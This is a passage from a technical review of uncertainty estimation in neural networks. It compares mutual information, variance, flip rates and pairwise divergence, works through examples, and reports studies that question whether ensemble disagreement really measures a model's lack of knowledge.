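The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose four passes estimate the distance to a car as 10, 10, 14 and 14 metres, each with a variance of 1. The estimates average 12 and have a variance of 4 around that average, so the total variance is 1 + 4 = 5 square metres. If all four passes had estimated 12 metres with a variance of 5, the total would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero.

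Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to return to the units of the prediction. For the car, this gives 1 metre for the aleatoric part, 2 metres for the epistemic part and 2.24 metres for the total. These values are easier to interpret, but the two parts no longer sum to the total. A network that returns only a mean has no σₜ² to average, so its aleatoric part has to come from a separate estimate of the noise.

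Entropy also works for numerical outputs, but it is less convenient. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, as it is for a Gaussian with a standard deviation below 0.242, although MI is never negative. The entropy of an average of several Gaussians also has no simple formula. Depeweg and colleagues estimated it from the distances between sampled outputs and warn that such estimates are difficult in high dimensions.

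The two measures can also rank inputs differently. If the passes for the car had split between 10 and 100 metres, the epistemic variance would be 2,025 instead of 4, but the MI would still be at most 0.693 because there are only two equally common predictions. Epistemic variance depends on how far apart the predictions are, while MI depends on how easily an observed outcome would distinguish them. Switching from metres to centimetres also multiplies both the aleatoric and the epistemic variance by 10,000 but leaves MI unchanged, which matters if a system compares predictors of different quantities.

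The variance split also applies to two-class predictions if we count one class as 1 and the other as 0. The total variance is then p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.25 for both A and B. All of A's variance is aleatoric, while B's is 0.0099 aleatoric and 0.2401 epistemic. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, prefers MI to "raw variance", arguing that variance is high near 0.5 whether or not the passes agree, while MI is zero whenever they agree. That objection applies to the total variance but not to the variance across passes, which is also zero when they agree.

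### How many passes are enough

With few passes, the MI estimate is too low on average. The estimate of expected entropy is a plain average over passes, so it is correct on average for any number of passes T. The estimate of total entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction, which varies from one set of passes to another. Because entropy is concave, this variation makes the estimate too low on average, just as the average of two points on the curve was lower than the curve's value at their midpoint. MI is total entropy minus expected entropy, so its estimate is too low by the same amount on average.

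If each pass on input B independently returns 0.99 or 0.01 with equal probability, the true MI is 0.637.

| Passes | Average estimate of MI | Chance that the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.319 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.495 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.586 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 0.621 | practically none |

The four passes in the earlier table happened to split evenly. If each pass were equally likely to give either outcome, all four would agree one time in eight, and the network would then appear to have no epistemic uncertainty about the input.

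When disagreements are small, the estimate is too low by about 1/T of the true value, for the same reason that a sample variance is too small if we divide by T rather than T − 1. A deep ensemble with five members would underestimate its MI by about 20%, and 30 dropout passes would underestimate it by about 3%. Multiplying each estimate by T/(T − 1) removes most of this bias. Without this correction, a system that weights predictors by MI would slightly favour those with fewer passes.

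The ceiling of ln T makes the problem worse when there are many classes. A five-member ensemble can't have an MI above ln 5 ≈ 1.609, even on a task with 1,000 classes, where ln 1,000 ≈ 6.908. Wimmer and colleagues note that the compute needed for training usually limits deep ensembles to five to ten members. They expect ensembles this small to systematically miss less likely predictions, which particularly affects the epistemic estimate.

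Two recent medical imaging studies settled on 30 passes. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) ran 10 to 100 dropout passes on brain scans, at dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6. The average total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties levelled off at about 20 to 30 passes. Raising the dropout rate increased all three. Maganti also found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 passes when labelling blood vessels in retinal images.

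We would expect an average to level off at about this point, since the shortfall is down to 3–5%. But averaging over many patients or pixels hides the random error in each one's estimate, which shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√T. A system that weights predictions one input at a time also needs the individual estimates to be stable.

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, tested this more directly by checking how many passes it takes to rank inputs consistently. Their networks predicted which of three proteins binds to a stretch of RNA. They ranked the test sequences by the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability, first with all the passes or ensemble members and then with only some of them. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and a tau of 0.90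 means that they put about 95% of pairs in the same order.

| Method | Full set | Tau with 5 | Tau with half the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 members | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MC dropout | 100 passes | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mean-field variational network | 100 passes | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Saran and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's ranking is stable from five members. The comparison with dropout favours ensembles less than it seems to, because each method is compared with its own full set. Five members are half of the ensemble's full set of ten, while five passes are a twentieth of dropout's 100. When both methods use half of their full set, their scores are almost the same. An ensemble of ten may also rank inputs rather differently from an ensemble of 100, which this test could not detect.

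They did not repeat the test with MI, but they compared the two scores using all the passes. The rankings by MI and by standard deviation had a tau between 0.85 and 0.98 across methods and datasets, so the test would probably give similar results with MI. But how the standard deviation is computed seems to matter. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues averaged it over all ten classes instead of using only the predicted class, and then needed 695 labels to reach 5% error, about twice as many as with MI.

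## Why mutual information tracks unstable predictions

Mutual information (MI) measures how far the stochastic passes disagree (Premise 2). Two other ways of writing MI, one exact and one approximate, show which disagreements raise it most.

### An average divergence from the mean

The KL divergence, which variational inference uses to compare distributions over weights, can also compare two predictions. For probability vectors p and q it is

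KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c) / q(c)).

This is the extra log loss we should expect if outcomes follow p but we forecast q. The average divergence of the passes from their mean prediction is

(1/T) Σ KL(pₜ ‖ p̄) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_c pₜ(c) ln p̄(c) − (1/T) Σ H(pₜ).

In the first term on the right, ln p̄(c) is the same for every pass, so averaging over the passes turns pₜ(c) into p̄(c) and the term into the total entropy. Subtracting the expected entropy leaves the MI. Statisticians call this average the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the passes. It is always finite because the mean gives a class zero probability only if every pass does.

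Suppose four passes give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.7, and their divergences from it are 0.0226, 0, 0.0257 and 0, which average 0.0121. The passes at 0.6 and 0.8 are equally far from the mean, but the pass at 0.8 contributes slightly more because the divergence depends on ratios of probabilities. The second class's probability changes by a larger ratio when it falls from 0.3 to 0.2 than when it rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

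### The variance approximation

MI is also a sum of one term per class, namely the average of p(c) ln p(c) over the passes minus the same function at the mean. To approximate a term, let μ be the mean probability of the class and write the probability on one pass as μ + d. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

(μ + d) ln(μ + d) ≈ μ ln μ + (1 + ln μ) d + d² / (2μ).

Averaged over the passes, d is zero and d² is the variance. Adding up the classes gives

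MI ≈ ½ Σ Var(p(c)) / p̄(c).

For the passes 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, the predicted probability of each class has a variance of 0.005. The approximation is ½ (0.005/0.7 + 0.005/0.3) = 0.0119, close to the exact 0.0121. It is much less accurate for the passes 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, where the variance is 0.2401 and the approximation gives 0.480, a quarter below the exact 0.637. This is because a second-order expansion is accurate only for small deviations from the mean.

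Both calculations divide by T when computing the variance. Toure and Stephens (2026) use this formula in *Not Just How Much, But Where* to attribute MI to individual classes, but they divide by T − 1. This corrects for few passes by a factor of T/(T − 1), which raises 0.0119 to 0.0159 when T = 4.

Dividing by the mean gives changes in rare classes more weight. If a two-class network's passes alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, the variance is 0.0001 and the MI is 0.0002. If they alternate between 0.01 and 0.03, the variance is the same but the MI is 0.0027, about 13 times as high. This weighting makes sense under log loss, because when the rare event happens, the loss is 1.1 nats higher for a forecast of 0.01 than for 0.03, while the losses for forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.04 nats.

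Raw variance has a related problem that Toure and Stephens call boundary suppression. The variance of a probability with mean μ can't exceed μ(1 − μ), so for a class with mean 0.01 it is at most 0.0099, however much the passes disagree. Dividing the variance by 2μ raises this limit to 0.495.

For rare classes, though, the approximation can be far too high. Suppose one pass in 100 gives a class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. The class's approximate contribution is 0.495, but its exact contribution is 0.046. Toure and Stephens therefore compute the ratio of the next term in the expansion to the variance term, and treat the approximation as unreliable when this ratio exceeds about 0.3. In this example the ratio is about 33. But the check can miss errors, because the next term depends on how skewed the probabilities are across passes. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01,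 the ratio is zero even though the approximation is a quarter too low.

MI and the approximation ranked inputs almost identically on real predictions. Toure and Stephens trained a Bayesian network to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs and ran 30 passes on each of 7,948 test images. The rank correlation between the two quantities was 0.998.

They then used the separate class contributions to decide which images to refer to a doctor. Two of the four grades require treatment, and the main measure was how often the network graded an eye with one of these grades as safe, summarised over all referral rates (lower is better). Referring by MI scored 0.436, referring by the larger contribution of the two grades scored 0.285, and referring by the larger of their raw variances scored 0.606. Comparing the contributions with raw variance is fairer than comparing them with MI, because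 both use the knowledge of which grades require treatment and MI does not.

Another baseline treated each dangerous grade as a separate yes-or-no question and added up the exact MI of the two answers. It scored 0.452, against 0.327 for the sum of the two approximate contributions. The approximation's advantage may come partly from the extra weight it gives to rare classes, and not from its closeness to MI. The advantage also depended on the source of the passes. With MC dropout, the score that had reached 0.285 rose to 0.419, about the same as 0.425 for MI.

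### Variance and label flips

Smith and Gal had already used the resemblance between variance and MI in 2018 to explain why the variance of the softmax outputs had worked well as a measure of uncertainty. They expanded the logarithm instead of the entropy, replacing ln p with p − 1, and obtained the plain sum of the class variances, which gives every class the same weight. For two classes with means of 0.5, this sum equals the weighted formula, but for passes that alternate between 0.01 and 0.03, it gives 0.0002, while the MI is 0.0027.

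The label-flip rate, another simple measure of instability, is the share of passes whose most probable class differs from the most common choice across passes. The table compares these measures on five two-class inputs. The last column gives an alternative to MI, the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of passes, including each pass paired with itself.

| Probability of the first class | Variance | Flip rate | MI | Pairwise divergence |
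|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.0050 | 0% | 0.0121 | 0.0245 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.2401 | 50% | 0.637 | 2.252 |
| 0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.0181 | 0% | 0.057 | 0.128 |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.0027 | 0.0056 |

The third input's label changes on every pass, but its MI is tiny because all four passes give nearly the same probabilities. The fourth input's label never changes, yet its MI is over 280 times as high. Its first class has a 40% chance of being wrong according to one pass and only 5% according to another. That difference matters when someone averages probabilities or compares the harm from different errors. If a system keeps only the label, the flip rate is a better measure of its instability, since a low MI doesn't guarantee that another pass would give the same label.

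The flip rate is often called the "variation ratio", but Gal and colleagues define that term as one minus the highest averaged probability. Their quantity measures lack of confidence in the averaged prediction, so it can be high even when all the passes are identical. For the fourth input it is 0.225, although no label flips.

With three or more classes, MI can be high even if the top class and its probability never change. Suppose a network always gives a lesion a 0.6 probability of being benign, but half its passes assign the other 0.4 to one type of cancer and half to another. The flip rate and the variance of the top class's probability are both zero, but the MI is 0.277. Whether this should reduce the network's influence depends on whether the system needs to identify the type of cancer or only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

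### Comparing passes with each other

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) propose replacing MI with the pairwise divergence in the table. They object to using the mean prediction as the reference in place of the true distribution, because it may not match any plausible model. In their example, pressing a button on a machine lights either a red or a green signal. Somebody knows that the same signal will light every time, but not which one. The mean prediction is an even split, which neither hypothesis predicts.

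They prove that the pairwise divergence is the sum of MI and the reverse mutual information, which is the average of KL(p̄ ‖ pₜ). When disagreements are small, these two parts are nearly equal, so the pairwise divergence is about twice the MI, as in the first and third rows of the table, and would rank inputs in almost the same order.

MI and pairwise divergence behave differently when confident passes contradict each other. Replacing 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.9999 and 0.0001 raises MI only from 0.637 to 0.692 but doubles the pairwise divergence from 2.25 to 4.60. For the machine with the button, MI is at its two-class maximum of 0.693 and the pairwise divergence is infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues consider infinity the right answer, since one hypothesis rules out what the other predicts with certainty. A weighting scheme would have to cap such values, or a single extreme pass could remove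 a predictor from the combination.

The other objection is that MI can't distinguish some differently shaped spreads. For example, passes spread evenly between 0 and 1 and passes that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 both have an MI of 0.193, but their pairwise divergences are 0.500 and 0.416, respectively.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 2,000 dropout passes through a network's last layer, and an ensemble of ten networks with different architectures. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen problem image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

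| Problem images | Dropout, MI | Dropout, pairwise | Ensemble, MI | Ensemble, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified photographs | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| Photographs of unfamiliar objects | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.829 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The pairwise measure did better with dropout on all three tasks, but not with the ensemble. For finding misclassified photographs, total entropy beat both measures, scoring 0.867 with dropout and 0.879 with the ensemble.

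MI did better than pairwise divergence in a later comparison by the same group. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) used ensembles of ten networks on four small-image datasets and discarded the most uncertain predictions first. Averaged over different numbers of discarded predictions, accuracy was 90.07% when they ranked by MI, 89.78% by pairwise divergence and 90.23% by total entropy. In an active learning test on handwritten digits, MI was the best of the epistemic measures and pairwise divergence was among the worst. Pairwise divergence is therefore not clearly better in practice, although the objection to using the mean as the reference still stands.

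The 2024 paper also found that the best uncertainty measure depends on which prediction the system uses. When a single network from the ensemble gave the answers, the average divergence of its prediction from the predictions of all ten networks was best at flagging its mistakes. The same reasoning should apply to a system that takes its answer from a run with dropout off and uses stochastic passes only to measure uncertainty. MI measures how much the passes scatter around their mean, which may differ from the answer with dropout off.

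### Masks, random starts and training data

So far "unstable" has meant that the passes differ, but the meaning of that difference depends on how the passes were produced. With MC dropout, MI measures how much the prediction varies with the random masks applied to one trained network. With a deep ensemble, it measures how much the prediction varies with the random initialization and the order of the training examples. Neither method directly shows whether the prediction would change with a different training sample from the same source.

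These sensitivities can be very different, and the one-weight dropout network is an extreme case. The masks alone gave its passes a standard deviation of 3, but with 10,000 observations, a different sample of data would hardly change its estimate. A different random start would not change it at all, because there is only one best weight.

Statisticians measure sensitivity to the data with the bootstrap. They draw random variations of the training set, refit the model to each and compare the results. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect this procedure to MI. They first prove that for n training examples, the MI under the exact posterior is approximately

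(1/2n) Σ σ²(c) / p(c),

where p(c) is the true probability of a class and σ²(c)/n is approximately the variance of the model's estimate of it across fresh training sets. This is the variance approximation again, with the spread across posterior draws replaced by the spread across possible datasets.

If a coin lands heads with probability p, the estimate of p from n tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the MI formula simplifies to 1/(2n). The MI is therefore about 0.0025 after 200 tosses and 0.00005 after 10,000, whatever the coin's bias. The MI from passes with a fixed dropout rate need not fall this way as the data grow.

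Their bootstrap estimator avoids the posterior altogether:

1. Give each training example a random positive weight.
2. Train the model on the weighted examples.
3. Repeat with new weights until there are B models.
4. Compute the MI from the B predictions, exactly as for stochastic passes.

Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of this estimate to the exact MI approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. They illustrate the result with a logistic regression on one input, where 100 bootstrap fits gave almost the same MI as 100 draws from the posterior.

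The proof makes twelve assumptions. The model must be able to represent the true distribution, and it must do so at only one setting of the parameters. The predictions have to change smoothly with the parameters, the prior must not exclude the true setting, and training has to come very close to the best fit. The other assumptions are more technical, such as limits on how often extreme predictions occur. Jain and Bates concede that the first two are doubtful for neural networks. The second fails for any ordinary network with hidden units, because swapping two units along with their weights changes the parameters but not the predictions.

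Training is also random, so they train several networks with different random seeds on each weighted dataset and split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. Suppose the two networks trained on one dataset return 0.6 and 0.8, and the two trained on another return 0.7 and 0.9. The MI over all four predictions is 0.035. The averages for the two datasets are 0.7 and 0.8, and the MI over these averages is 0.007, which is the part due to the data. The remaining 0.028 is the average MI within each dataset, which is due to the seeds.

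Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. They trained 25 networks on each of 25 weighted datasets (for ImageNet, ten networks on each of ten datasets). They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the unweighted data. The first two columns of numbers are slopes of fitted lines, with the seed part as the unit.

| Task | Data part | Ensemble MI | Rank correlation of ensemble MI and seed part |
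|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions, 900 photographs | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News, 120,000 articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The seeds contributed more than the data on every task, and the ensemble's MI closely followed the seed part. The data part was largest for the skin lesions, which had only 900 images. Cutting CIFAR-10 to 5% of its size raised the data part only from 0.11 to 0.21. Resampling whole examples with replacement, which leaves some out, raised it to 0.24. If anything, these figures overstate the effect of the data, because an average over 25 networks still contains some randomness from the seeds. That randomness alone would add about 0.04 to the slope, or 0.10 with ten networks.

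On the other hand, brief training may have increased the effect of the random seeds. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data, and their individual accuracy averaged 83%, against 89% for the ensemble. Networks trained to higher accuracy might depend less on their seeds.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimator that is correct for large datasets. The experiments support the claim that ensembles capture most of this estimator, but the theorem doesn't justify the claim that this is why they work, so their success still needs another explanation. The theorem assumes that only one parameter setting is correct and that training comes very close to the best fit. Under these assumptions, networks with different seeds end up making almost the same predictions, so the seed part should become negligible as the data grow. Instead,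 it dominated in all four experiments, which suggests that these networks are far from the conditions of the proof.

The evidence on dropout masks is more limited. Jain and Bates trained a small digit classifier and approximated 100 bootstrap fits without retraining it. They used influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change if a training example counted for more or less. The resulting MI had a correlation of 0.5 with the MI from dropout, but was about ten times smaller. They suggest that their estimate is too low because it starts from a single trained network and so leaves out the randomness of training. The high dropout rate could also explain the gap, since it increases the spread of the passes regardless of the data.

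If most of an ensemble's MI comes from random starts, its averaged prediction can be much more stable than the MI suggests. Averaging 25 networks divides the variance due to their random starts by 25, but the MI measures disagreement between single networks, so it doesn't fall as the ensemble grows. Jain and Bates therefore suggest that training more networks may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. In that case, a scheme that down-weights a large ensemble's averaged prediction because of its MI would largely be penalising variation that the averaging has already removed.

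## Whether the split separates noise from lack of knowledge

Premise 3 is that an ensemble's disagreement counts as lack of knowledge. It is not obvious why it should if most of the disagreement comes from the ensemble's random starts, but researchers still state the premise without much hedging. Ruijs and colleagues describe mutual information (MI) as "the reducible portion of uncertainty". The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split standard in active learning and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

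The premise contains two claims: noise in the outcome does not raise MI, and ignorance does. Most of the objections concern the second.

### Whether MI is largest when a model knows nothing

Wimmer and colleagues start from properties that measures of uncertainty ought to have. What they measure is a belief about the class probabilities, such as somebody's belief about a coin's bias. In words, the properties are:

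- No kind of uncertainty is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the belief settles on a single set of class probabilities.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are largest for a uniform belief, which treats every set of class probabilities as equally plausible.
- Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty. (A weak version requires only that they don't fall.)
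- Shifting a belief towards even odds, without changing its shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty.
- Shifting a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

MI lacks the third property. Suppose somebody has a uniform belief about a coin's bias p. They give heads a probability of 1/2, so the total entropy is 0.693. The expected entropy is

∫ [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] dp = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2,

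with p running from 0 to 1, which leaves an MI of 0.193. Somebody else knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Their MI is 0.693, the maximum for two classes, as it was for the machine with the red and green signals. The second person knows much more about the coin and has an MI over three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. The split also labels 72% of the first person's uncertainty as noise, although they have no idea how noisy the coin is.

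MI also lacks the last property, because it changes when a belief shifts without changing its spread. A belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 has an MI of 0.027 nats, and shifting it to between 0.45 and 0.85 raises this to 0.030 nats. Wimmer and colleagues report a larger gap, 0.04 against 0.08 bits, but the second value should be 0.043 bits. The effect is serious only for probabilities near 0 or 1.

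They also mistakenly claim that MI lacks the fourth property. Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises MI, because the total entropy stays the same while the expected entropy falls, since entropy is concave. Their example changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and even there MI rises, from 0.168 to 0.193.

The third property conflicts with the strict version of the fourth. We get the second person's belief from the uniform belief if we replace each possible bias p with a two-headed coin with probability p and a two-tailed coin otherwise. This spreads the belief out without changing its mean, so the fourth property requires the second person to be more uncertain than the first, which the third property rules out. No measure can satisfy both, so we have to choose whether "uncertain" means having widely spread hypotheses or having no opinion about them. MI uses the first meaning. The uniform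 belief is a good reason not to call MI a measure of ignorance, but it doesn't make MI incoherent.

Wimmer and colleagues have a separate objection to adding the two parts. If a model has no information, and its total and epistemic uncertainty are both at their maximum on the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves an aleatoric part of zero, even if the outcome is very noisy. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the noise. MI starts low, which avoids this problem, but the expected entropy then includes noise for which the model has no evidence.

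Wimmer and colleagues found the same difficulty in trained networks when they trained ensembles of ten on growing shares of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The values below, from their supplement, are fractions of the maximum entropy.

| Share of training images | Total entropy | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
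| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The test photographs are equally ambiguous in every row, but the expected entropy falls from 0.71 to 0.05 as the training set grows. Much of the expected entropy, which the split treats as noise, therefore came from lack of knowledge. MI is also lower when the networks are trained on 1% of the images than on 2%, although they had learned less.

MI's share of total entropy also depended on the source of the passes. With 1% of a set of handwritten digits, the share was 34% for a deep ensemble and 99% for a Laplace approximation.

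The ensemble did better when the experimenters added noise by shrinking the digits to 3 by 3 pixels, which removes most of the information in them. Expected entropy rose from 0.005 to 0.529, while MI rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. Wimmer and colleagues count this small rise against MI, arguing that noisy data should also be harder to learn from. That seems too strict, because the exact MI for a tossed coin hardly depends on the coin's bias and so doesn't rise with noise either.

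### MI as a forecast of what data would teach

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats a model's current expected entropy as an estimate of irreducible uncertainty, and MI as an estimate of reducible uncertainty. Irreducible uncertainty is the entropy the model's prediction would have if it had collected data until there was nothing left to learn. Reducible uncertainty is the drop from the prediction's current entropy to that level. If the model can represent the truth and updates its beliefs correctly, these are the best estimates it can make under squared error, but they can still be far off in any particular case.

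With a uniform belief about the coin, the MI is 0.193, which is how much entropy is expected to fall eventually. The actual fall is 0.693 if the coin has two heads and zero if it is fair. Entropy can also rise. After three heads in three tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 0.8, the entropy is 0.500 and the MI is 0.084. If the coin is actually fair, more tosses will raise the entropy to 0.693.

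Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that MI helps in choosing which data to label because it estimates how much information the next label will give about the model's parameters better than it estimates the eventual fall in entropy. Active learning chooses a few labels at a time, so this short-run gain matters more. In the coin example, MI equals the short-run gain exactly. The first toss provides 0.193 nats of information about the bias whichever way it lands, whether the coin is fair or two-headed.

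They checked this in simulations with two simple models that allow exact inference. Over 50 runs with between 1 and 1,000 observations, MI was closer to the short-run gain than to the long-run fall in entropy, and both errors shrank with more data. They don't claim this holds in general, but it fits their active learning results, in which choosing by MI beat choosing by total entropy even though total entropy predicted the long-run fall better.

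Active learning results are therefore weak evidence for Premise 3, because MI can be useful for picking informative labels even if it is a poor measure of how much of the current uncertainty would eventually go away.

### Ignorance that more training data cannot remove

How much uncertainty is reducible also depends on which data one can collect, and Young bases a proof on this. In the proof, a hidden switch is up or down with equal probability, and inputs come from two regions. Each label in region A is a fair coin toss regardless of the switch's position, while each label in region B gives that position. All the training data come from region A, but the model has to predict a label in region B.

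The training data contain no information about the switch, so the right prediction for region B stays at 0.5, with a total entropy of log 2, or 0.693. Somebody who knew the switch's position would make no mistakes, so the expected entropy is zero and the MI is also 0.693. These values don't depend on the number of training examples, but a single label from region B reveals the switch's position and reduces the MI to zero.

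In a noisy version, labels in region B match the switch 90% of the time, and the MI is 0.368. Young proves that k labels from region B reduce the MI to at most 0.6ᵏ, which is about 0.006 after ten labels. If only one training example in 10,000 comes from region B, the average MI is still at least 0.09 after 7,800 training examples.

Young uses this to show that the field's definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its measure. The field defines uncertainty as epistemic if more data would explain it away. More data would not explain away the uncertainty about region B, yet the measure counts all of it as epistemic.

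Young grants that the contradiction disappears if "more data" was always meant to include data from elsewhere, but reducibility then depends on where the data come from. In practice, "more data" also usually means more of the same data. Active learning systems sample more from the usual source when MI is high, and developers validate uncertainty estimates by showing that they shrink as the training set grows. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that needs data from a different source.

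New data can even increase MI. Suppose a model predicts the result of a hidden fair coin flip, and its unknown parameter is the result of a second, independent fair flip. Knowing the parameter wouldn't help predict the first flip, so the MI is zero. If the model is then told whether the two results match, the parameter determines the outcome and the MI rises to 0.693, although the predicted probability of heads is still 0.5.

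None of this counts against Premise 3. In region B, the MI is high because the model lacks a piece of knowledge, as the premise requires. But the further idea that ordinary training data will lower the MI is wrong.

### Ensembles that agree on a guess

Those results concern exact MI, which nobody can compute for an ordinary network. Young's other results, which are more damaging, concern MI estimated from an ensemble.

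Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy two-region problem and repeated the experiment ten times. The estimated MI averaged 0.231 near the start of training and 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value was 0.368 throughout.

The MI estimate fell to almost zero because training succeeded in minimizing log loss. The switch is up in half of the problems and down in the other half, so predicting 0.5 in region B gives the lowest log loss, and every network learned to do so. Some draws from the true posterior would have predicted 0.1 and others 0.9, and their disagreement would have given the right MI. The trained networks still had a total entropy of about 0.693, but the split attributed practically all of it to noise.

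Young's first theorem on ensembles generalises this collapse. It assumes that a single best predictor exists, that the networks can represent it, and that training converges to it from any random start. These assumptions describe networks trained on a large collection of related problems, which learn to output the averaged prediction directly. Young's examples include prior-fitted networks, which train on synthetic datasets, and models that learn a task from examples in their input. The theorem does not cover an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset, because many different networks fit the same data.

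A second theorem covers a simple version of that case, a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover, and leaves the random initial values in place everywhere else. At an input x, the variance across the ensemble is

α² ‖Px‖²,

where α is the standard deviation of the initial weights and Px is the part of x that the training inputs don't cover. The exact posterior variance is τ² ‖Px‖², where τ is the standard deviation of the prior on the weights. Doubling α therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance without any change in what the data reveal. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula for the ensemble matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

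Young concludes that ensemble disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the true epistemic uncertainty. This is too strong for the linear case, because the ensemble and posterior variances both contain the factor ‖Px‖². An ensemble with a fixed α therefore ranks inputs exactly as the posterior would, and only the scale is arbitrary. Young places practical ensembles between the two regimes, and neither theorem applies to them directly.

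### Averaging inside large models

Averaging can also make disagreement vanish. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles, each averaging the predictions of M networks. As M grows, these averages approach the same value, so the MI between members approaches zero.

The networks still disagree within each group. As with the split between data and seeds, the total MI is the MI between groups plus the average MI within them. Suppose each network is equally likely to return 0.99 or 0.01. The MI over many such networks is 0.637. If we put them into groups of 25 and compare only the groups' averages, the MI is about 0.02. The remaining 0.62 is the average MI within the groups.

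Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, combining them into larger and larger groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, MI fell as the groups grew. It also became slightly worse at telling these photographs from ordinary ones. Part of the fall in MI must come from the shrinking number of groups, because an MI estimate from two predictions is too low by about half, and one from 24 by only about 4%. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by using ten groups throughout. Kirsch fitted a curve to four points and increased each group from 1 to 64 networks. The disagreement between groups still shrank, even far from the four points.

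The more speculative part of the argument is that a single wide network may behave like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers at several widths. As the networks became wider, their MI collapsed on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy barely changed. But MI separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first reported the effect of width, found much worse detection when they trained such networks on CIFAR-10.

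Kirsch looked for a hidden ensemble in one of the widest networks by learning ten masks, each of which kept a different subset of the network's weights. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much MI as ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, training rewarded the masks for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement rather than recovered it from the original network. Kirsch agrees that the result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

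Kirsch defends MI as a measure of how much a model could learn from data, but objects to computing it from predictions that have already averaged out the disagreement.

### Benchmarks that test the two parts

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the split on a larger scale. It computed the rank correlation between expected entropy and MI for twelve methods that produce several predictions per input, including MC dropout and deep ensembles. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

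*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* defines success as each estimate following its own kind of uncertainty and being nearly unrelated to the other kind. Two estimates that rank images almost identically can't meet that definition. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet's training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. One was the entropy of a single ordinary network. The other, tuned on corrupted images like those in the test, measured how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

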